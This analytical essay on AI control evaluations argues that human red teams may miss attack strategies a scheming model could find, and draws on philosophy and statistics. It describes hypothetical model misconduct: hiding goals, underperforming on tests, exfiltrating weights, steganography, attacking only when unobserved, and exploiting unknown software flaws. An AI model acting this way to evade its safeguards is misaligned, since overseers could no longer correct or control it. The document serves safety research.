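# Attack strategies a scheming AI model might find that human red teams cannot anticipate

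## What a red-team estimate says about a scheming model

A scheming model is an AI model that pursues aims its developers do not share and hides this from them. AI safety researchers worry that such a model, if it can write software and use a company's computers, could work against its makers while appearing helpful. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split scheming into three properties. The model is misaligned, meaning that its objectives differ from those its developers intended; covert, meaning that it hides those objectives and its abilities from its overseers; and strategic, meaning that it carries out plans with several steps. The harms they list include the model copying itself to servers outside its developers' control, tampering with its successor's training data, and sabotaging safety research. All of these could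 happen inside the company that built the model, before any customer uses it.

Balesni and colleagues think the science is too young for a safety argument to rest on the claim that a capable model would not scheme. In a control evaluation, researchers therefore assume that the model is scheming and test whether its safeguards would prevent serious harm. The safeguards are everything around the model meant to prevent or catch harmful actions, from limits on what it can access to the people and programs that review its work.

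A model that hides its aims has a reason to do badly when its developers ask it to demonstrate an attack, so a human red team plans the attack instead. A red team attacks a system, often with AI tools, to find out how it fails. It looks for strategies, or plans for causing harm despite the safeguards, and tries them out. The red-team estimate is the success rate of the best strategy the team finds, used as a measure of risk.

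Balesni and colleagues write the overall risk as a product, which helps to show where this number belongs:

P(harm from scheming) = P(model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes harm, if it schemes)

A control evaluation concerns only the last factor. Evaluators assume that the model schemes, which sets the first two factors to one. This can overstate the risk but cannot understate it, so any underestimate must come from the last factor, and therefore from the red team's list of strategies.

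### Why people call the estimate conservative

A conservative estimate puts the risk at or above its true level, and an optimistic one puts it below. There are good reasons to expect a red team's estimate to be conservative. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists three advantages that a red team has over the model. The red team has private knowledge of the safeguards, it can more easily try an attack, watch it fail and improve it, and it can use AI assistance. A deployed model may have to guess how its safeguards work, and it may get very few attempts, since a clumsy one could expose it.

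Differences in motive are another reason a red-team estimate may overstate the risk from a real model. The red team works full time on causing harm within the test, while a real model may have no such aim or may lack the skill to act on it. This argument depends on the red team actually trying. Balesni and colleagues say a control evaluation assumes, among other things, that the incentives of attackers and defenders fit the purpose of the test. For example, a red team might stop looking for attacks early if its employer is impatient to release the model.

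The red team's handicaps are less visible. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) explains that security red teams usually work from a profile of specific attackers' goals, resources and preferred techniques. A red team can build that profile from the traces that criminals and intelligence services leave, but scheming models have left nothing comparable. No one has observed a scheming model beat a control evaluation with a strategy that the evaluation's designers had missed, so the red team has to imagine how one would act, and it does so with human habits of thought. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will inevitably miss some routes to harm, and that an AI system might devise strategies the team never considered.

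### The condition for a conservative estimate

Let *s(a)* be the chance that strategy *a* succeeds. Let *R* be the set of strategies the red team tested, and *M* the set of strategies the model can find. The red-team estimate is the maximum of *s(a)* over *R*. If *a\** is the strategy the model would choose from *M*, the estimate is conservative only if

*s(a\*)* ≤ max of *s(a)* over all *a* in *R*

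A strategy's chance of success depends on who carries it out, so the left side refers to the model's attempt and the right side to the red team's.

To meet this condition, the red team needs only one strategy that does at least as well as whatever the model would pick, not a list of everything in *M*. The model may misjudge the safeguards and choose a poor strategy over its strongest one, so the red team may not need to match its best option. Clymer and colleagues set a similar condition when they require a red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with the AI system at identifying strategies. Balesni and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the red team is *more* capable than the model at getting past the safeguards.

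An invented example shows how the condition can fail. Suppose the red team's best strategy, A, succeeds 2% of the time. The model knows less about the safeguards, so it would succeed with A only 0.5% of the time. If A is the model's best idea, the red-team estimate overstates its chance of success by a factor of four. Now suppose the model can also find strategy B, which the red team never tested and which succeeds 10% of the time. If the model chooses B, the estimate is too low by a factor of five, even if the red team measured A accurately.

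In practice nobody knows whether B exists. Suppose the model finds and chooses B with probability *p*, and otherwise falls back on A. Its overall chance of success is then 10% × *p* + 0.5% × (1 − *p*), which passes 2% once *p* exceeds about 16%. The estimate is therefore still conservative on average for someone who puts *p* at one in twenty, but not for someone who puts it at one in three. The tests of A give neither person much help in estimating *p*. This is the main difficulty with red-team estimates, which come with no measure of how much of *M* the red team covered.

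More information and practice for the red team do help. They raise the right side of the inequality, and a high enough figure there will absorb untested strategies that are only somewhat better than the tested ones. AI tools and repeated attempts may also turn up new strategies, and so enlarge *R* itself. But an advantage in carrying out a known strategy does not make up for failing to think of a much better one. (The figure for A carries its own uncertainty, since even a long run of failed attacks leaves some positive success rate possible.)

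### Missed instances and missed kinds

An unanticipated strategy is one that the model can find and the red team did not test. Researchers have suggested four places where such strategies might come from:

- The model might find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who maintain the software, perhaps one that human experts have overlooked for years.
- It might use steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content so that an inspector does not suspect it exists.
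- It might know quirks of its own behaviour that no outsider has noticed.
- It might choose its moment by means of evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that a test is under way, and attack only when it is not.

An omission makes the estimate less reliable if the red team has missed a whole kind of attack than if it has missed one instance of a known kind. If the team tests attacks through the software flaws it knows and the model uses a different flaw, the results still provide some information. The safeguards that caught the tested attacks may also catch this one, and the developers at least know that they should allow for flaws they have not found. If nobody on the red team thought of software flaws at all, the developers have no related results to reason from and quite possibly no safeguard designed for that kind of attack.

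The same division appears in the assumptions that Balesni and colleagues set out for tests of dangerous abilities. First, the developers' map of harmful capabilities must be complete. Second, either the tests must cover every item on the map, or failure on the existing tests must strongly predict failure on the missing ones. The prediction condition allows for missed instances. For items missing from the map, Balesni and colleagues suggest more experts, more investment and regular updates, but they say there is no agreed procedure for ensuring completeness.

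Company practice can make a red team more likely to miss a kind of attack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the chipmaker NVIDIA a score of 10% for its plans to act on red-team findings. NVIDIA intended to use such findings in its risk assessment, but only for risks it had specified in advance. The paper recommends open-ended red-teaming, and new risk modelling whenever that red-teaming uncovers something novel. A red team with a fixed list of topics can find new instances of those topics but has little opportunity to add a topic.

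### Why finding no problem does not show low risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent survey of the evidence, also cautions that the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low. It cites earlier work in which red teams often missed bugs, particularly when they had limited access or resources, and warns that red-teaming may miss "important classes of risks". It adds that researchers have questioned whether the method gives reliable and reproducible results. What the exercise covers depends on who sits on the red team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use.

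That passage is about red-teaming in general, much of which involves people trying to get forbidden answers from a chatbot. Its concern about limited access applies less to control evaluations, where the red team may study the safeguards in detail. Its warning about whole classes of risk still applies in full, because access to the safeguards does little to help a team think of attacks it would otherwise miss. The team's composition also matters, because if different people would have produced a different *R*, then the maximum over *R* depends partly on who was on the team.

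Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. This affects control evaluations less than most tests, because the red team supplies the hostile intent instead of waiting for the model to reveal its own.

### The estimate inside a case for deployment

A red-team estimate usually serves as evidence in a larger argument called a safety case. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. They suggest it should show that the probability of catastrophe is below some threshold, such as 0.1% over the deployment period. Safety cases are older than AI safety, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces them from engineering fields where failure can kill people to their current use in carmaking,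 healthcare and high-rise building safety.

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four groups: the AI cannot cause a catastrophe, the safeguards would stop it, it would not want to, or a trustworthy AI adviser vouches for it. The first two both assume a red team that is competitive at finding strategies. Clymer and colleagues think developers might be able to justify that assumption for systems that could automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy, measured by economic value. They are doubtful about systems whose work humans can no longer reliably check, because such systems might also produce evasion plans that humans could not invent. However, they note that a model cannot spend all its computing power on planning an escape, so superhuman output at work need not mean superhuman plans for getting past safeguards.

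They suggest two ways to support the premise. Developers could test how well the model plans, or show a margin of safety by finding that it fails even much easier versions of the dangerous task. Both arguments were easier to make in 2024, when GPT-4 was an example of a model apparently far from being able to smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A planning test is also reliable only if the model tries its best. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has worked through hypothetical safety cases for a model whose developers cannot rule out deliberate underperformance on tests or interference with monitoring. A poor planning score from such a model is weak evidence that *M* is small.

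Outside reviewers can find some of what an internal team misses. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the abilities needed for harmful scheming. That argument assumed that severe harm would require concealment at the level of the most skilled humans. The reviewers responded with accidents that involved no concealment, such as the one at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, when faulty software sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Such accidents show that the developers' account of how harm happens left out a kind of pathway, though they don't prove that a model would find one on purpose. Six people working part-time for three months were able to spot the omission, but a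 review like this can still miss strategies that the reviewers don't think of either.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) faced that limit in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, when they built a trial safety case for a fictional robotics company with an AI coding agent. One objection they left open is that an AI may use strategies with no human analogue, so a comparison with human-level skill may understate the risk. They had no alternative threshold to offer. They judged the objection less serious for the case as a whole, because the case had come to rely mainly on the safeguards around the model rather than on the model's inability.

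This argument has some merit, because a safeguard that closes off a whole route, such as cutting a machine's connection to the outside world, makes both listed and unlisted strategies less likely to succeed. But Barrett and colleagues had not yet gathered evidence that their safeguards work, and if that evidence comes from a red team, the objection still applies in another form. The developers no longer need to know whether the model is as skilled as a human, but they need to know whether the humans who tested the safeguards thought of anything as good as what the model would try.

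## Philosophical arguments about strategies nobody has thought of

Several general arguments suggest that people cannot foresee everything a capable planner might do. If these arguments are right, a red team's list of strategies will stay incomplete however hard the team works. That alone would not make the red-team estimate too low, because the team needs only one strategy as good as the model's. Whether the estimate is too low also depends on how good the missing strategies are likely to be.

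### Options that people cannot hold in mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, named one version of the problem in 2015. He called an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all of its options there in their minds, and he developed the idea in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article in the online reference work Arbital. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the observer and the domain. The article gives the example of a novice facing a strong chess program, who cannot imagine everything it might do on the board but knows that it won't knock the board over.

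Yudkowsky expects unanticipated strategies only in rich domains, which Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes as ones where more computing power keeps finding better solutions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because anyone can work through all the possible moves. A problem with one hidden solution and no clues leading to it, such as guessing a long random password, is not rich either, because intelligence hardly helps an attacker who can only guess. A safeguard that leaves the model only such a problem to solve gives it little room for an unanticipated strategy, although the model may look for a way around the password instead.

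An agent can surprise people without being more intelligent than they are. It may be less competent overall but search a part of the domain that people handle badly, and Yudkowsky thinks this describes most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things. Even a red team more capable than the model could therefore miss an odd strategy, although most of a weak planner's odd ideas will be bad. The risk is greatest where developers have designed the safeguards around attacks that people tend to think of.

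In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent's plan relies on facts that people do not know, so they would not recognise it as a good plan even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand running river water over nearby surfaces, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

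In the weak form, a strategy never comes up for the red team. In the strong form, it might come up, perhaps as a suggestion from an AI tool, but the team would discard it as nonsense. Trying suggestions without first judging them is a partial remedy. A working air conditioner would persuade the 11th-century reader, and a red team can likewise run an attack it does not understand, provided that the test environment reproduces whatever the attack relies on. But if the tool produces more suggestions than the team has time to try, someone has to choose among them and can still dismiss an attack that would have worked.

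People disagree about how common the strong form is. An article on the discussion site LessWrong collects arguments on both sides. On one side, human psychology is complicated and poorly mapped, and past discoveries about how to exploit it were often surprising. Earlier generations were also wrong if they thought they knew all the rules of nature. On the other side, chemists know enough to say that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. AI Impacts, a research group, adds that chaos makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence that starts with a little uncertainty, so a model couldn't rely on a plan that depends on such a prediction.

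The air conditioner is an imperfect comparison for a model and its red team. Its inventors could draw on centuries of experiments that people in the 11th century didn't have, so their advantage was not simply better thinking. A model that learns mostly from human writing draws on much the same experiments as its red team. To have a strategy of the strong kind, it would need to discover something new, or know something about itself or the software around it that nobody has written down.

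### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. According to his account, quoted in LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the more general claim that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in a domain too complicated for perfect play.

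The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play those moves yourself and play as well as it did. So if you cannot play that well, you cannot predict all of its moves. Similarly, a red team cannot always predict the plans of a better planner, because if it could, it would plan just as well.

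The principle applies to people working without help from a machine. One reader objected, in a comment on the article, that a person could in theory work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Nobody has time for that, but a red team can do something equivalent faster by running the model and asking for its plans. However, a scheming model, unlike a chess program, has a reason to hide its best plan.

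Even where Vinge's principle applies, people can often predict an outcome without being able to predict the moves that lead to it. Deep Blue's programmers did not know where it would move, but they knew it would try to win, and they could be more confident that it would succeed as they made it stronger.

A thought experiment in the LessWrong article separates the two kinds of prediction. Someone assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible next moves, and an imaginary player called RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The person expects the same moves from both players at every turn, but expects a much easier game against RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a strange move, its search has probably found something good, whereas RandomBlue's strange moves are probably blunders.

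Red teams may leave ideas off their list because each seems unlikely to work, then mistakenly treat anything the model does outside that list as a random choice from those poor ideas. But a capable model would have picked its strategy because it expected that strategy to succeed.

Chess also has a way of putting numbers on outcomes. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on results. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score, counting a win as one and a draw as a half, is

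*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The Elo formula predicts a player's expected score from the difference in ratings, without reference to any move. A player who is 200 points ahead has an expected score of about 76%, and one who is 400 points ahead about 91%. So perhaps developers could measure how well a model plans instead of trying to list its plans. A rating would reflect strategies that nobody had listed, as long as the model used them in the rated contests.

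That condition is hard to meet. Ratings come from many games within a connected pool of players, so they cannot show how champions from different eras would have fared against each other. Developers would need many scored contests that closely resembled the real situation, in which the model and the red team attacked comparable safeguards. The model would also have to try its best, as in any test of planning.

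A single rating can mislead even when everyone tries. If planner A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, their ratings would come out equal, and the formula would predict an even match between any two of them. A model that searches differently from people might well have a similarly uneven record, doing badly against most safeguards and very well against a few.

A player rated 200 points below an opponent still has an expected score of about 24%. Clymer and colleagues offer 0.1% as a possible limit on the risk of catastrophe, and the rating formula requires a gap of about 1,200 points to bring the expected score that low. Players that far apart seldom meet, so there is little evidence that the formula holds there, and a model in use for months may get more than one attempt. A rating would be more useful as a warning. If the model planned better than the red team in fair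 contests, developers would have good reason to doubt the red-team estimate, but a modest win for the red team would fall well short of showing that the risk is tiny.

### Theories nobody had considered

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford has studied a similar gap in human imagination. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, and Stanford argues that this method fails when they have not thought of all the serious ones. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* lays out his argument in four steps, which run roughly as follows:

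1. In some field, scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of a serious alternative to it.
2. Scientists are therefore probably not good at thinking of all the serious alternatives in that field.
3. Ruling out rivals is reliable only for people who can think of all the serious alternatives.
4. Scientists in that field therefore probably cannot rely on ruling out rivals.

The evidence for the first step is historical. Kyle Stanford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, cites the progression from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, Newton's and today's. The evidence available when each earlier theory was dominant also strongly supported later theories that nobody had yet imagined. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, summarises a case from biology. Darwin thought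 that parents' features directly caused the similar features of their offspring, and did not consider that inherited material might be the common cause of both.

The argument "Every attack we tried failed, so the model's attack would fail too" seems to have a similar form, with attacks in place of theories. But scientists who rule out rival theories need the true one to be on their list, while a red team can leave out the model's strategy if it has tested an equally effective one. The third step therefore requires more than a red team needs.

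It also matters that some theory must be true, whereas there may be no attack that works. Ruhmkorff's later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, has a model of scientific belief that makes the difference easier to see. A scientist divides her belief among the theories she knows and a catch-all, the possibility that all of them are false. Suppose she starts with 20% on the best theory, 20% on the catch-all and 60% on known rivals. If experiments refute every rival, she ends with 50% each on the best theory and the catch-all. She cannot easily become more confident in the best theory, because it is hard to find evidence against a theory nobody has stated.

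Suppose a red team starts with a 20% chance that some listed attack works, a 10% chance that only an unlisted one does, and a 70% chance that nothing works. Every listed attack then fails. If these failures carry no information about unlisted attacks, the 10% rises to 12.5% and the 70% to 87.5%. The team is in a better position than the scientist, but repeating the same attacks will not improve it. To end up 99.9% confident that nothing works, starting from the same 70%, the team would have had to give the unlisted attack only about 0.07% at the start. In practice, the failures usually do carry some information about missed attacks of a known kind, though much less about missed kinds.

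The red team is in a worse position than the scientist because a scheming model searches for whatever will get past the safeguards, whereas the laws of nature do not depend on what a scientist fails to imagine.

### What Stanford's critics say

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith object that Stanford's cases concern individual scientists, and other people may think of what Darwin missed. Ruhmkorff notes that the scientific community filled all the gaps Stanford describes fairly quickly by historical standards. Stanford has replied that the space of possible theories may have no definite bounds, so a community could search forever without exhausting it. He has also argued that modern scientific institutions have become more conservative and give researchers less freedom to explore alternatives.

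The community objection is a good argument for letting many independent groups attack a system. It gives less reason for confidence in a single red team that has a few weeks and works in secret, because that team's position is closer to Darwin's than to that of biology as a whole. A developer also needs to find the missing attack before the model uses it, whereas biologists could wait decades for the right theory of inheritance.

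Ruhmkorff separately objects that being bad at noticing serious alternatives doesn't show that any exist, just as being bad at spotting tigers doesn't show that there are probably always tigers around. He thinks Stanford's sample is biased because it consists of theories that scientists later replaced, so in every case there was an alternative to miss. The history is equally compatible with what he calls scarcity, the view that each field has relatively few plausible alternatives. If so, past failures may even be encouraging, because they leave fewer ways to be wrong.

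The same bias affects stories about attacks that testers failed to imagine, because a system whose testers thought of everything produces no such story. These cases can show that testers miss attacks when there are attacks to miss, but they cannot by themselves show how often that is the case.

*Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record* (Magnus, 2009) defends a limited version of Stanford's argument that must be applied case by case. If one of five people in a secluded manor must have committed a murder, and evidence clears four of them, the fifth is guilty. Someone could always question whether the list of suspects is complete, but in an ordinary case there may be no other possibility worth taking seriously. That judgment also depends on what people know at the time. A physicist in 1785 would have been right to dismiss special relativity as far-fetched if someone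 had proposed it. Similarly, a red team may have good reasons to ignore an attack that later works, so its estimate can be wrong even if nobody was careless.

Ruhmkorff doubts that people can tell which cases are safe. Stanford's own examples include scientists who were wrongly sure they had covered every possibility. A list can also be complete without being useful. "The earth's rotation fully explains the sun's apparent motion, or it does not" covers every possibility, but the second half is too vague to test. A threat map that ends with the entry "other attacks" is also complete, but that entry is too vague to test.

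*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* raises a different difficulty, that Stanford never defines what makes an alternative relevant. Red teams can define relevance more clearly than scientists can. An overlooked strategy is relevant if the model could find it and would succeed with it more often than the best tested attack did. But nobody can apply this definition to a strategy they haven't thought of.

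Much of the dispute is about who carries the burden of proof. The philosopher Philip Kitcher asks sceptics to produce a rival theory before he will worry about one. That is reasonable in science, where suspending belief in every theory would do some harm and little good. But a developer who presents a safety case claims that risk is low and has to support that claim. Ruhmkorff accepts that ruling out rivals leads to full belief only if there is some reason to think that no serious ones remain. His criticisms weaken Stanford's claim that overlooked alternatives probably exist, but they do not give a developer that reason.

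### What a general procedure cannot decide

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can correctly decide, for all programs, whether they will cause harm. Such a program could have checked an AI model without people having to list every harmful strategy. The proof builds on Alan Turing's result about the halting problem, which is that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

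No checker can always tell whether a program would harm people, because such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program *T*, sealed off from the outside world so that it cannot hurt anyone, we can write a new program that runs *T* and, once *T* has stopped, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when *T* stops. A checker that could tell whether the new program causes harm could therefore also tell whether *T* stops.

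The result rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that particular programs may still be easy to check. They note that formal verification can prove facts about restricted classes of software and is used in areas such as train scheduling. They doubt it could help with a superintelligence, because people would want such a system to tackle problems like epidemics and poverty, with the state of the world as its input.

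They compared the task to finding "busy beavers", the very simple computers that do the most before stopping when they start from a blank memory. No general method can find them for every size of machine, and in 2021 about 40 machines with five internal states remained unresolved. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled the five-state case. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines, 13 of which needed individual arguments, and shows that the longest-running machine that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. The mathematician Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this. However, the proof took a collaboration of hundreds of people, and Blanchard and colleagues believe that some six-state machines are mathematically hard.

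Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI systems that always stop. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of work on each input, so someone could in principle check its output for every input. But an input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible values. For 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of ordinary text, that is about 2 × 10^90, far too many to check. Developers also lose the guarantee that the system will stop if they run the network in a loop that can go on indefinitely, as they may do when they turn it into an agent, but they can restore it by setting a fixed limit on the number of steps.

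Checking also requires a rule for which outputs are acceptable, and Melo and colleagues regard writing that rule as the main practical difficulty. People will struggle to write a rule that catches a plan they would not recognise as harmful.

The theorem has little bearing on any particular red-team estimate. It applies equally to phone apps, which people use every day without proof that they are harmless. A control evaluation covers one model behind one set of safeguards and allows a small chance of error, whereas the theorem is about being right every time. The theorem does mean that developers should not expect a universal checker to replace the work of understanding the system they have built.

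### Domains small enough to list

The proof also assumes that the program has some harmful action available. Developers can try to take such actions away, and if they restrict a model enough, the red team's list of possible strategies might be complete. Tic-tac-toe is restricted enough for this. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, so a computer can go through them all, and even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

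That completeness disappears quickly as the model is allowed to do more. A model that answers 20 yes-or-no questions has about a million possible sets of answers, while one that writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10^400 possible texts. Even a list of all the million sets of answers would cover only the model's outputs, and the harm would come from what people did after reading them. A red team would have to consider those reactions too, so it would again have to reason about human psychology.

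Yudkowsky objects that every computer is part of a larger world. He imagines a tic-tac-toe player that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The game is simple, but the player's options extend beyond it. The LessWrong article leaves open whether, under the best conditions, someone who sealed an AI in a computer with no rich way of communicating could be closer to 20% or 80% confident of having contained it.

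The strength of this objection depends on the model. An ordinary tic-tac-toe program contains no information about radios or bystanders, so its programmer can ignore both. A general-purpose model has been trained on text about both, although building a radio out of a processor takes far more than knowing that radios exist. Restrictions therefore work best on systems with little knowledge or ability outside their task, which are not the systems that most need control evaluations. The ordinary permissions of an AI agent that installs software, reads web pages and sends messages to engineers already give it more options than anyone can list.

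## Statistical limits on what failed attacks can show

Suppose a red team attacks a set of safeguards 300 times and fails every time. Its attacks may never work, or they may work once in a thousand attempts, since an attack with that success rate has about a 74% chance of failing 300 times in a row. The failures can be used to calculate an upper limit on the success rate, but that limit applies only to the kinds of attacks the team tried. A scheming model might try a different kind of attack, or try the same kind at a better moment.

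### The rule of three

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 failed attempts, the bound is about 1%.

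The 95% measures how reliable the method is. If the true success rate were above 1%, fewer than one red team in twenty would see 300 failures in a row. To conclude that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, you also need a prior, a view of how likely each success rate was before the test. A prior in which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely gives almost exactly the same bound.

It takes about 3,000 failed attacks to bring the bound down to 0.1%. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) calculates that 99% confidence in the same figure takes 4,602. This calculation assumes that the tests accurately represent real use and that testers recognise every failure of the system. In a control evaluation, the safeguards fail when an attack succeeds, so the evaluators would have to notice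 every successful attack. They would also have to choose each kind of attack about as often as a scheming model would, and nobody knows how such a model would choose.

### How much a clean record should change someone's mind

Evaluators can report a clean record as a bound, or they can ask how far it should shift someone's belief that the risk is high. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers the second question with a likelihood ratio. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, written at the research laboratory of the security company APIsec, but its mathematics is simple enough to check by hand.

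The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the risk is high, divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result should change nobody's mind, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence of safety. If *h* is the high rate of harm and *l* the acceptable one, a clean record of *n* independent trials has the ratio

[(1 − *h*) / (1 − *l*)]^*n*

Kaur applies this to 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. For rates of 0.1% against 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should afterwards give the higher one a probability of about 44%. For rates of 1% against 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. A clean record is therefore good evidence about common failures but not about rare ones.

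More trials help, but Kaur argues that a more discriminating procedure strengthens the evidence much faster. If an expert campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the lower pair of rates. If the campaign would instead succeed 85% of the time against the acceptable system, even five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than that single one. Kaur made up these success rates to show the effect. Real ones are scarce because developers rarely report how often their red teams succeed against a system they know to be dangerous.

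Kaur suggests measuring this with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. For a control evaluation, developers could similarly plant a weakness in the safeguards and see whether the red team finds it. But developers can only plant weaknesses they have thought of. Suppose the team finds 90% of planted weaknesses, would find only 10% of weaknesses to unanticipated kinds of attack, and never succeeds against sound safeguards. A failed campaign then cuts the odds of an anticipated weakness by 90%, but cuts the odds of an unanticipated one by only 10%.

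Evaluators can also easily count too many trials. If an expert makes a hundred attempts and bases each on the results of the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because the attempts are not independent. Variations on a template cause a similar problem. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 300 attempts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones.

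### What a success rate measures

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for meaningfully comparing two such rates. The quantities behind the rates must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its own quantity accurately (measurement validity).

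Chouldechova and colleagues find that some well-cited studies of jailbreaking, the practice of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, compare attack success rates that were measured differently. For example, one study may give the attacker a single attempt while another takes the best of several. An attack that works 5% of the time in a single attempt would work at least once in ten independent attempts about 40% of the time.

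They therefore want researchers to start from a threat model that specifies what counts as success, how often each harmful goal comes up, and the conditions under which the attacker works. A success rate is then an estimate for that threat model only.

The red team's best rate and the model's also come from different threat models. This mismatch is harmless where it favours the red team, but the two sides may also consider different attacks, and nobody can say in advance which side that favours.

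A clean test record can provide no information about attacks from a different source. Kaur points out that if all the harm lies in a region that the tests almost never reach and the real attacker almost always does, the tests can come out clean while the real attacker nearly always succeeds. Only an assumption linking the two sources rules this out. Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages from real users and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the messages. Those messages came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

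### Estimating what the same search would still find

A red team cannot list the attacks it has missed, but its record of the attacks it has found gives a clue to how much more it would find if it kept looking. Ecologists sampling insects in a rainforest face the same problem when they want to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a species they haven't caught yet. They can use the Good–Turing estimate, which is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of insects caught.

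*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this method to software testing, with kinds of program behaviour in place of species. If 1,000 tests have produced 12 kinds of outcome that appeared exactly once, the chance that the next test shows a new kind is about 1.2%. Any one of the 1,000 tests, had it come last, would have shown a new kind only if no other test had produced the same kind of outcome. This is true of 12 of the tests, so if all the tests come from the same random source, the next one should have about a 12 in 1,000 chance of showing a new kind.

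Böhme's main example is a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically, running on a common image-processing library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and had taken 447 paths through the code only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours the estimate was below one in a million. The fuzzer had found no crash by then, and since a crash would count as a new kind of outcome, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. In tests on six programs, with a total of about eight months of fuzzing, such estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, even though the fuzzer changes its search in response to what it finds.

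The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 1992 that nobody can extrapolate in this way from tested to untested software. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour varies smoothly, but software can behave quite differently on nearly identical inputs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, replies that modern estimators do not assume smoothness. It is easy to write a program with a branch that random inputs almost never reach, but Böhme says typical programs are not like that. This reply is reasonable for random testing, but less reassuring about an attacker who can read the code, notice the branch and write an input that reaches it.

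Böhme states that the estimate holds only for inputs that this fuzzer can generate and flaws that the checking software can recognise. The same limits apply to people. If a red team has tried 30 strategies and 24 of them are the only one of their kind, the estimate gives an 80% chance that its next idea will also be of a new kind, so the team should carry on. If every kind has come up several times, the estimate falls to zero, which suggests that the team has nearly exhausted its own ideas.

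A scheming model and a human red team would draw their ideas from different distributions, so a kind of attack that makes up one in a million of the team's ideas could make up a tenth of the model's. Adding a second team helps, partly because the overlap between the two teams' findings can be used to estimate roughly how many attacks both have missed. But this estimate is a poor guide to attacks that neither team would ever consider.

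### The effect of searching further

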